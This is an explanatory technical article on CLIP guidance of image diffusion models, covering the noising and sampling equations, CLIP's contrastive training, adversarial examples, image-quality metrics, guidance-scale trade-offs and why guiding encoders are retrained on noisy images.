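# CLIP guidance of image diffusion models, and how it can exploit the scorer

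## Diffusion models, CLIP and the measures used to judge images

CLIP guidance steers an image diffusion model toward a text prompt. At each step of generation, it adds the gradient of a similarity score computed by CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The added gradient can raise the score without improving the picture, and a person can often see this from the artefacts it leaves.

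### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. To learn how, it needs examples of images at every stage of corruption, and these are cheap to produce. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a clean image $x_0$ and corrupted it over $T = 1{,}000$ steps. Step $t$ shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise (an independent bell-curve draw for every value) of variance $\beta_t$, which rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since Gaussian noise on top of Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, there is no need to run the steps one by one. One formula gives the noisy image at any step:

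$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of noise with variance 1. Under this schedule, the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 at the halfway point, and the noise has a weight of about 0.96. By the last step the image's weight is about 0.006, so $x_T$ is effectively pure noise.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs a prediction of the noise. Training repeats a short loop: draw an image, a step and some noise at random, mix them by the formula above, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error

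$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Ho and colleagues derived this loss by dropping the weighting from a more principled one, a bound on the likelihood of the data. This shifts training effort toward heavily noised images and away from nearly clean ones, which need little denoising. It also produced their best samples.

Generation runs the corruption backwards. The sampler draws $x_T$ at random and then applies the same update at every step:

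$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$$

Each step subtracts a small share $b_t$ of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise $z$ (none at the final step). Large-scale features of the picture settle first and details last. Sampling can use fewer than a thousand steps. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI text-to-image system whose network also takes the caption as input, used 150 steps in the base model for most of its sample images.

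The same procedure has a second description, and guidance is easier to understand from it. At each noise level the noisy images have some probability density $p_t$, high where plausible noisy images lie and low elsewhere. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$. It has the same shape as the image: for every pixel value it gives the direction and strength of the nudge that would make the whole image more probable. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat learning this gradient as one of three equivalent ways to set up a diffusion model. A noise-predicting network supplies it almost for free, through a relation that *Single-Image Depth from Defocus with Coded Aperture and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) states in full:

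$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The minus sign is needed because the noise moved the image away from the plausible region, and the gradient points back towards it. Nichol and colleagues write only that the noise and the gradient are proportional, which hides the sign. Any other quantity that depends smoothly on the pixels has a gradient of the same shape, and guidance adds such a gradient to the gradient of the log-density. The literature also uses "score" for an unrelated quantity, the number that CLIP assigns to an image and a caption. Below, "the score" on its own means the gradient of the log-density only where diffusion is the subject.

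### The clean-image estimate

Partway through sampling there is only a noisy image, but the noising formula can be turned round to give a one-step prediction of the finished one. Put the network's predicted noise in place of the true noise and solve for $x_0$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This clean-image estimate is an average. Many clean images, each with its own noise, could have led to the same $x_t$, and the network cannot determine which one did. Training on squared error pushes its estimate toward their mean. *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) proves this briefly by splitting the expected squared error of any guess into two parts: the spread of the possible clean images around their mean, which no guess can reduce, and the squared distance between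 the guess and that mean. The second part is zero only when the guess is the mean itself, $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$.

Suppose a noisy image is equally compatible with a face turned left and a face turned right. The estimate that minimises the expected squared error is the two faces superimposed, which looks like no real photograph. With more noise, more images are compatible, and their average keeps only what they have in common, roughly the layout and the main colours. Ho and colleagues completed the same noisy picture of a face several times and found that the completions differed only in fine detail when the noise was light, but shared only large-scale features when it was heavy.

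The estimate is also numerically unreliable at high noise levels, because any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. On the schedule above, that factor is about 3.4 at the halfway point and nearly 160 at the noisiest step. So early in sampling, the only inputs available for an ordinary image model are poor ones, either the noisy image or a blurry, unreliable estimate.

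### What CLIP's similarity measures

CLIP consists of an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which output vectors of the same dimension. The similarity of image $x$ and caption $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a number between −1 and 1. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the cosine equals the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(c)$.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. They had first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption and found it slow, since people describe the same picture in so many ways. The task they settled on is easier: given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, work out which caption belongs to which image. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes about a billion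 possible pairings, nearly all of them wrong. Training raises the cosine of the true pairs and lowers the rest. For each image the model turns its similarities to all the captions in the batch into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(c_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(c_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The loss penalises a low probability for each image's true caption. A second term does the same for each caption's true image, compared with all the other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the softmax separates similar values. Training also adjusts $\tau$, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100.

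CLIP's scores become probabilities only after a softmax over a list of captions, so each caption's probability depends on the others in the list. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that $1/\tau$ is 100 and a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "a dog on a beach" and 0.25 with "a bowl of soup". If those are the only captions, the first gets a probability of over 99%. Adding "a wet spaniel on a beach" at 0.33 lowers that to about 5%, although the first caption's cosine is still 0.30. The probabilities sum to one even if every caption is false, so neither the score nor the softmax output is the probability that a caption is true of the image.

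The cosine alone guarantees even less. Training rewards whatever separates the right caption from thousands of others drawn from the web, and a picture's general subject and style are often enough to do that. The exact number of objects seldom matters. The results of Radford and colleagues fit this reading. Without training on any of the labelled examples in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories, their best model picked the right category 76.2% of the time. It was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. Replacing a bare category name with "A photo of a" followed by the name also improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. A high cosine therefore means that an image and text resemble pairs that went together in the training data more than they resemble pairs that did not. This makes the cosine useful for ranking,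 but it leaves a lot unspecified as a target for optimisation.

### Adversarial examples

A change that a person can hardly see can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such an altered image an "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses much the same definition. Szegedy and colleagues found the changes by optimisation, searching for the smallest one that would produce a chosen wrong label. They made the image classifier AlexNet label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

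Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends much more on the change's direction than on its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Distortions tuned to fool it, of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every value shifts by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This total grows with $n$ even though each shift is too small to see, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Deep networks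 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur, and showed that a single gradient calculation is usually enough to find a change that causes an error. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the digits they altered this way.

Like many methods for making adversarial examples, CLIP guidance computes the gradient of a learned network's output with respect to the pixels, and it repeats the calculation at every step. Unlike an adversarial example, a generated image has no correctly labelled original, and the changes need not be small. Nichol and colleagues suspected CLIP guidance of finding adversarial examples, by which they meant images that get a high similarity to the prompt without matching it correspondingly well.

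Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made against one network often fool another. In their tests on digits, error rates on the other networks ranged from 2% to 87%. The examples transferred often enough that a second network of the same general kind is not an independent check on the first.

### Inception Score, FID and CLIP score

The usual automatic measures of image quality are themselves outputs of learned networks. *Inception Score*, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) proposed for an earlier family of image generators, rests on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The classifier assigns each generated image $x$ a set of category probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, and $p(y)$ is their average over all the generated images. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) writes the measure as

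$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right]\right)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The value runs from 1 to 1,000, higher being better. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many categories. Real photographs do not enter into it, and neither do prompts. A generator that produced one convincing picture per category, over and over, would get full marks.

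*Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, does make the comparison with real images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as a more consistent alternative to Inception Score. It uses the Inception network again, but takes the internal features, a long vector per image, in place of the category probabilities. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of those vectors over real images and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ over generated ones,

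$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID is calculated for a set of images rather than individual ones, and it does not measure whether images match their prompts. It also depends on which real images are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model against the training set and 5.24 against the test set.

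*CLIP score*, the measure that takes the prompt into account, is the average similarity between generated images and their prompts, computed with CLIP's two encoders. Nichol and colleagues used one of OpenAI's released CLIP models and multiplied the cosine similarity by 100. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a closely related metric, written as one word. It multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and replaces negative values with zero, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) sets out. A cosine of 0.30 becomes 30 on one scale and 0.75 on the other, so figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which scale each uses.

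*CLIPScore* reported that its metric correlated more closely with human judgement than existing image-caption metrics did, though it performed less well on news captions, which require background knowledge. The tests used captions written for existing images, so they are much weaker evidence that the score is reliable for images generated with CLIP guidance. In the study by Nichol and colleagues, human raters disagreed with the CLIP score.

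## How the CLIP gradient changes a sampling step

Guidance takes a diffusion model that produces images in general and makes it produce images that fit a condition $c$, such as a category or a caption. It does this during sampling, without retraining the model. The method comes from Bayes' rule. At any noise level, the density of noisy images that fit $c$ is

$$p(x_t\mid c) = \frac{p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)}{p(c)}$$

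Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to the image then removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model already supplies the first term on the right. The second requires a classifier that takes a noisy image and outputs the probability of $c$. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives this identity as a way to control generation. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) scaled it up to large image models in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* and called it classifier guidance.

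### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

An ordinary sampling step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the step's fresh noise. Once the label is known, the distribution to draw from is

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) \propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,p(c\mid x_{t-1})$$

The last factor does not involve $x_t$, because $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$ with more noise added and so holds no further information about the label.

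Drawing from this product exactly is impractical, because the classifier's log-probability can have any shape. Dhariwal and Nichol used an approximation that they credit to Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Write $\ell(x)$ for $\log p(c\mid x)$ and replace it near $\mu$ with a straight line, $\ell(x)\approx\ell(\mu)+(x-\mu)^\top\nabla\ell(\mu)$. The logarithm of the product is then, up to constants,

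$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top\nabla\ell(\mu)$$

and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac12\big(x-\mu-\Sigma\nabla\ell(\mu)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(x-\mu-\Sigma\nabla\ell(\mu)\big)$$

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance, and its mean has moved by $\Sigma\nabla\ell(\mu)$. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiplied the gradient by a guidance scale $s$, which makes the new mean

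$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The straight line approximates $\ell$ well if $\ell$ curves little over the distance that one step's noise covers. Using more steps reduces the noise per step, which improves the approximation. The algorithm also makes a second, smaller approximation by taking the gradient at the current image $x_t$ instead of at $\mu$, as in the derivation.

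Some samplers add no fresh noise, so they have no Gaussian to shift. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol went back to the sum of gradients and corrected the predicted noise. With the scale included, the correction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

Putting $\hat\epsilon$ into the update of Ho and colleagues shifts the mean by $s\beta_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times the gradient. If $\Sigma$ is $\beta_t$, this shift is within about 1% of the one derived above at every step of their schedule.

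### Replacing the classifier with CLIP

An ImageNet classifier can only guide toward the categories on its list. Dhariwal and Nichol suggested that a version of CLIP for noisy images could guide toward a caption instead, and Nichol and colleagues built this for GLIDE later the same year. They put the dot product of the two encodings where the log-probability had been:

$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid c) = \mu(x_t\mid c) + s\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

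In GLIDE, the unguided mean already depends on the caption, so the CLIP gradient adds a second influence from the same text. The formula applies equally to a diffusion model trained without captions.

The dot product is not a log-probability, however. The logarithm of CLIP's softmax probability $P(c\mid x)$ has the gradient

$$\frac1\tau\Big[\nabla_x\big(f(x)\cdot g(c)\big) - \sum_j P(c_j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\big(f(x)\cdot g(c_j)\big)\Big]$$

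CLIP guidance keeps the first term in the bracket and drops the second, the term that pushes the image away from the competing captions. A pixel change that raises the similarity to every caption by the same amount gives no evidence about which caption is right. Its contributions to the two terms cancel in the full gradient, but CLIP guidance keeps its full contribution to the first term.

Replacing a true log-probability with a similarity also removes the reference point for $s$. With a log-probability, $s=1$ gives the conditional density from Bayes' rule. If the cosine is multiplied by 100, as CLIP does before its softmax, $s$ must be divided by 100 to get the same images. Nichol and colleagues chose a scale of 2.0 for CLIP guidance by trying several values and asking people which images were better. That value can't be compared with a scale of 2.0 for a classifier, or for a CLIP model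 with different units.

### One guided step, in order

A single step of CLIP guidance, from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, runs as follows.

1. Encode the prompt to get $g(c)$. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the sampler does this once and reuses the vector.
2. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ to get $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
3. Run CLIP's image encoder on $x_t$ to get $f(x_t)$. GLIDE uses an encoder trained on noisy images for this; users of public CLIP usually encode the clean-image estimate instead.
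4. Take the dot product $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$, a single number.
5. Backpropagate from that number to the pixels, that is, apply the chain rule backwards through the encoder's layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the result is one number per pixel value, or 12,288 numbers for GLIDE's base images of 64 by 64 pixels.
6. Multiply the gradient by $s$ and by $\Sigma$.
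7. Add the result to $\mu$.
8. Add Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The sum is $x_{t-1}$.

CLIP guidance adds a forward and backward pass through the image encoder to each sampling step. The next step starts from the shifted image, so the diffusion model's prediction may reverse part of the shift or build on it.

The factor $\Sigma$ makes the effect of the CLIP gradient depend on the stage of sampling. In the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\beta_t$ is 200 times larger at the noisiest step than at the cleanest. With $\Sigma=\beta_t$, a gradient of a given size moves the image 200 times further at the first step, when the image has hardly any content for CLIP to encode, than at the last.

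### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the image is a single pixel value. The diffusion model proposes a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, the similarity rises with a slope of 1.5, and $s$ is 2. The new mean is

$$0.2 + 2\times0.04\times1.5 = 0.32$$

The standard deviation is 0.2, so guidance has moved the mean by 0.6 of a standard deviation.

If the similarity really is a straight line, this is exact. Reweighting the Gaussian by $\exp(s\cdot1.5\,x)=\exp(3x)$ gives the exponent

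$$-\frac{(x-0.2)^2}{0.08}+3x = -\frac{(x-0.32)^2}{0.08}+0.78$$

The constant disappears when the density is rescaled to integrate to one. What remains is a Gaussian with mean 0.32 and the old variance.

Now suppose the similarity is $1.5(x-0.2)-2.5(x-0.2)^2$, which has the same slope of 1.5 at 0.2 but flattens out and peaks at 0.5. Reweighting by the exponential of twice this function still gives a Gaussian, but with mean 0.286 and variance 0.029. The guidance formula uses only the slope at 0.2, so it still puts the mean at 0.32, a shift 40% too large. If the variance before reweighting is 0.0004, as in a sampler that takes much smaller steps, the formula's shift is only 0.4% too large.

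A high guidance scale makes the error worse. At $s=20$ and the original variance, exact reweighting puts the mean at 0.44, just short of the peak. The formula puts it at 1.4, far beyond the peak, where the similarity is lower than at 0.2. So a large $s$ can overshoot the region of high similarity, whether or not the scorer is accurate.

### The distribution guidance aims for

Multiplying each step's Gaussian by an exponentiated similarity suggests a target for the finished images:

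$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(s\,f(x)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

The diffusion model's density $p(x)$ acts as a prior, which is high for images like those in its training data. The exponential acts as a reward. Lai and colleagues write the same expression for a general reward and list CLIP similarity among the examples. $q$ is the distribution that maximises $s$ times the average similarity minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$, so a larger $s$ trades more resemblance to the training data for a higher score.

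A small difference in cosine can outweigh a large difference in the diffusion model's probabilities. Suppose the diffusion model assigns equal probability to two images with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25. If $s$ is 2 and multiplies the plain cosine, the better match becomes about 1.1 times as probable as the other. If the cosine also carries CLIP's factor of 100, the better match becomes about 22,000 times as probable. It would still be 22 times as probable even if the diffusion model had assigned it a thousandth of the other's probability. Guidance also reduces diversity because it concentrates most of the probability on a few high-scoring images.

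With a classifier, the reward factor is $p(c\mid x)^s$. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, describes $s$ as an inverse temperature, so values above 1 sharpen the classifier's part of the distribution and leave the prior unchanged. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, illustrate the effect in two dimensions with three classes, each a round Gaussian. As they raised the guidance scale, each class lost its round shape, and most of its probability collected in a small region away from the other two classes, where the classifier was most confident. Strong guidance therefore favours the samples that are hardest to mistake for another class over the most typical members of their own.

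A real sampler only approximates this target, even with perfect networks and infinitely small steps. Guidance reweights the density of *noisy* images at each level, and these reweighted densities do not in general fit together into one denoising process that ends at $q$. Lai and colleagues prove this for the noise-free form of sampling, and Dieleman added a correction to his essay after a reader pointed out that guidance modifies the noisy densities. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form of the quantity whose gradient would be exact. For CLIP similarity it is

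$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(s\,f(x_0)\cdot g(c)\big)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

This is an average, taken after exponentiating, over all the clean images that $x_t$ could turn into. Suppose there are two equally likely images, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.20. If $s$ is 2, the expression divided by $s$ is about 0.25, the plain average. If $s$ is 200, it is nearly 0.30, because the image with the higher cosine dominates. No single similarity computed from the noisy image can be right for both scales. A classifier at $s=1$ avoids this problem because averaging $p(c\mid x_0)$ over the possible clean images gives exactly $p(c\mid x_t)$, which a classifier trained on noisy images estimates directly. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) called estimating the exact term in the general case an open problem and proposed training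 a separate network to do it. CLIP guidance uses $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$ instead.

### What the guidance scale did in 2021

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect of the scale on 256×256 ImageNet images. They guided two diffusion models, one trained without labels and one that received the category as input. Besides FID and Inception Score, they reported precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones. Recall, their measure of diversity, is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

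| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

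For the model with labels, raising the scale from 1 to 10 further increased Inception Score and precision, but recall fell from 0.52 to 0.32 and FID doubled. FID depends on both quality and diversity, so it is best at an intermediate scale. The gain in Inception Score is weak evidence of better pictures because, as Ho and Salimans point out, guidance favours the same easily classified images that score highly on this measure.

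The model without labels did worse at a guidance scale of 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, than with no guidance. In early experiments, Dhariwal and Nichol found that the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended category, but the images did not look like they belonged to that category. Raising the scale brought the probability close to 100% and produced recognisable animals. The learned gradient was evidently not the true one, and a larger scale partly made up for the difference.

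In theory, guiding a label-conditioned model at scale $w$ should match guiding an unconditional model at $w+1$, because the conditioned model already contains one factor of $p(c\mid x)$. In practice, Ho and Salimans note, guiding the conditioned model gave the best results.

Dhariwal and Nichol tuned the scale even though they were using a real log-probability. In runs of 250 steps, they settled on 0.5 for images 128 pixels wide, 1 for 256 and 4 for 512. With a noise-free sampler and only 25 steps, they used 1.25, 2.5 and 9. When they raised the scale from 0 to 5.5 with the starting noise held fixed, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all.

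Newer generators have better FID scores than these, but CLIP guidance involves the same trade-off. When Nichol and colleagues raised the guidance scale on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, precision and CLIP score improved while recall and FID got worse.

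## Why CLIP encoders were retrained on noisy images

The public CLIP model was trained only on clean images, but the image is mostly noise for much of sampling. This causes two problems, which retraining the image encoder on noisy images is meant to reduce. First, the encoder receives inputs unlike its training data, so its output may have little to do with the picture under the noise. Second, a network's output can change sharply between nearly identical images, which makes its gradient unreliable even where the output is accurate.

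### A clean-trained classifier on noisy faces

The most detailed measurements of how noise affects guidance come from classifiers rather than CLIP. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small network, MobileNetV3, to predict the label "female" for photographs in CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity faces. One copy learned from clean photographs, and the other from photographs with diffusion noise added at the level of a randomly chosen step. Their diffusion model used 400 steps.

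The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first 25% of the noising steps. At the 25% mark, the noise schedule weights the clean image by about 0.88 and the noise by about 0.48, so a person could probably still make out the face. The classifier was therefore useless for more than three-quarters of the noise levels that sampling passes through.

Guidance uses the gradient, so Vaeth and colleagues also measured how stable the classifier's outputs and gradients were. Write $h(x)$ for the logits, the classifier's raw outputs before the softmax. They mixed a clean image with the same draw of noise at two neighbouring steps, which gives two images that differ very little, and calculated

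$$S_l = \frac{\|h(x_t)-h(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}, \qquad S_g = \frac{\|\nabla h(x_t)-\nabla h(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}$$

The logit sensitivity $S_l$ is the change in the outputs per unit of change in the image, and the gradient sensitivity $S_g$ is the same ratio for the gradient. If $S_g$ is high, guidance pushes the image in quite different directions from one step to the next. The clean-trained classifier was far more sensitive than the noise-trained one on both measures.

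### Guidance without noise training

Giving the classifier the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy image $x_t$ avoids retraining. On the CelebA faces, this restored high accuracy and made the gradient much more stable, though not as stable as the noise-trained classifier's. It also needs much more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

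Vaeth and colleagues then smoothed the gradient over time. At each step, the sampler updates a running average $m$ with the new gradient $g$ and uses $m$ for guidance:

$$m \leftarrow \lambda m + (1-\lambda)\,g$$

With $\lambda=0.99$, each new gradient contributes 1% to the running average. The average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for this so that guidance would be weak in the early steps, when the gradient is least reliable. Even with a constant gradient, the average would take 69 of the 400 steps to reach half the gradient's size.

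This closed the gap in $S_g$, especially over the less noisy half of the steps. But part of the improvement comes from averaging itself, which makes neighbouring guidance directions similar whether or not they are right, so the finished images are a better test.

Without either remedy, the classifier trained on clean images pushed the image so far off course that sampling produced no usable images. With both remedies and a guidance scale of 150, the CelebA images had an FID of 29.37 against the whole dataset and 13.9 against only the photographs with the target label. The 13.9 was better than any corresponding result from the classifier trained on noisy images.

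Vaeth and colleagues repeated the test on synthetic pictures of three kinds of sports ball, with baseballs as the target. Guidance raised the share of images classified as baseballs from 29.63% to 91.05%. FID against real baseball pictures improved from 155.19 to 18.52, while FID against the full set worsened from 54.37 to 69.64, as expected when a sampler produces mostly one category. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face images, they guided a diffusion model that others had trained. More than 99% of the 1,024 images received the target label. FID against the target class fell by 7.52, and FID against the full set rose by 5.1.

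The accuracy figures are weak evidence because the classifier that judged the images had also guided their generation, so an adversarial image would pass the same test. FID against the target class is more convincing because it depends on a different network.

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, separates the effects of the two remedies. The experiment used images of four kinds of ball and a different stabiliser, Adam, which also divides the averaged gradient by a running estimate of its size. The classifier trained on clean images classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. Its guidance directions at successive steps were almost at right angles, as random directions in a space with so many dimensions usually are. The table gives the share of guided images that the guiding classifier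 assigned to the target class.

| Remedy | Clean-trained classifier | Noise-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63% | 96.88% |
| Clean-image estimate | 39.06% | 81.25% |
| Adam | 15.63% | 92.19% |
| Both | 85.94% | 78.13% |

Each figure comes from only 64 images, so small differences mean little. The large differences support treating the two problems separately. Stabilising the gradient did not help when the gradient was meaningless, and making it meaningful without stabilising it gave only part of the possible gain. The remedies made results worse for the noise-trained classifier, which had neither problem to the same degree.

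These results suggest that a scorer trained on clean data can sometimes guide as well as one trained on noisy data. However, they come from one small architecture and from tasks with two to four possible answers, whereas CLIP has to compare an image with any caption a user might write.

### The same problem in CLIP

*Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (Ramos, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of CLIP on unfinished images from Stable Diffusion XL. This text-to-image model denoises a compressed representation of the picture, called a latent. The researchers used a simple linear formula to turn each noisy latent into a rough colour image for CLIP. They compared public CLIP with a version whose image encoder they had fine-tuned on such images.

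In one test, the encoder had to pick the correct caption from five, four of which were deliberately altered to be false. Between steps 21 and 30 of 50, public CLIP was correct 14.5% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, while the fine-tuned version was correct 50.6% of the time. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, only from 14.7% to 19.4%.

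Ramos and colleagues also used the scores to choose the best of several unfinished images for a prompt. At step 20, the images chosen with public CLIP were no better than the average candidate. Over steps 21 to 30, fine-tuning CLIP raised the VQAScore of the chosen images from 0.657 to 0.709. VQAScore uses a separate question-answering model to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Choosing among finished images with public CLIP gave a score of 0.747.

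Public CLIP fails on noisy inputs, and fine-tuning fixes much of the problem. But Ramos and colleagues used the scores only for ranking, and a score that ranks images well may still have an adversarial gradient.

Training on noisy images also cannot recover what the noise has destroyed. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) describes several scorers trained on noisy latents, including a fine-tuned CLIP. The scorers for fine-grained qualities, such as whether lettering in the image is correct, gave a useful signal only in the least noisy third of the process, because there is no lettering to judge before then.

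### Why noise makes a score smoother

The second problem is how fast a score can change as the pixels change. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance between two inputs. $S_l$ is the same kind of ratio, calculated for particular pairs of images. A small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of any small change to the image, including an adversarial one.

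Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove that averaging over noise limits this constant. Take any loss $\ell$ whose absolute value never exceeds $C$. It can be as jagged as you like, and can even jump. Now average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the image:

$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

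The Lipschitz constant of $\hat\ell$ is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

The proof works by taking the derivative of the noise instead of the loss. The average is an integral of $\ell$ against a Gaussian centred on $x$, and moving $x$ moves only the Gaussian. Differentiating the Gaussian gives

$$\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

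The component of $\epsilon$ in any single direction is a standard normal variable, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Since $\ell$ is never larger than $C$, the slope in that direction is at most $0.80\,C/\sigma$.

For a cosine similarity, $C$ is 1, so the bound is 0.89 when $\sigma$ is 0.9 and 7.98 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. A one-pixel example reaches the bound. If the score jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, its slope there is infinite, but averaging over noise turns the jump into a ramp whose steepest slope is exactly the bound.

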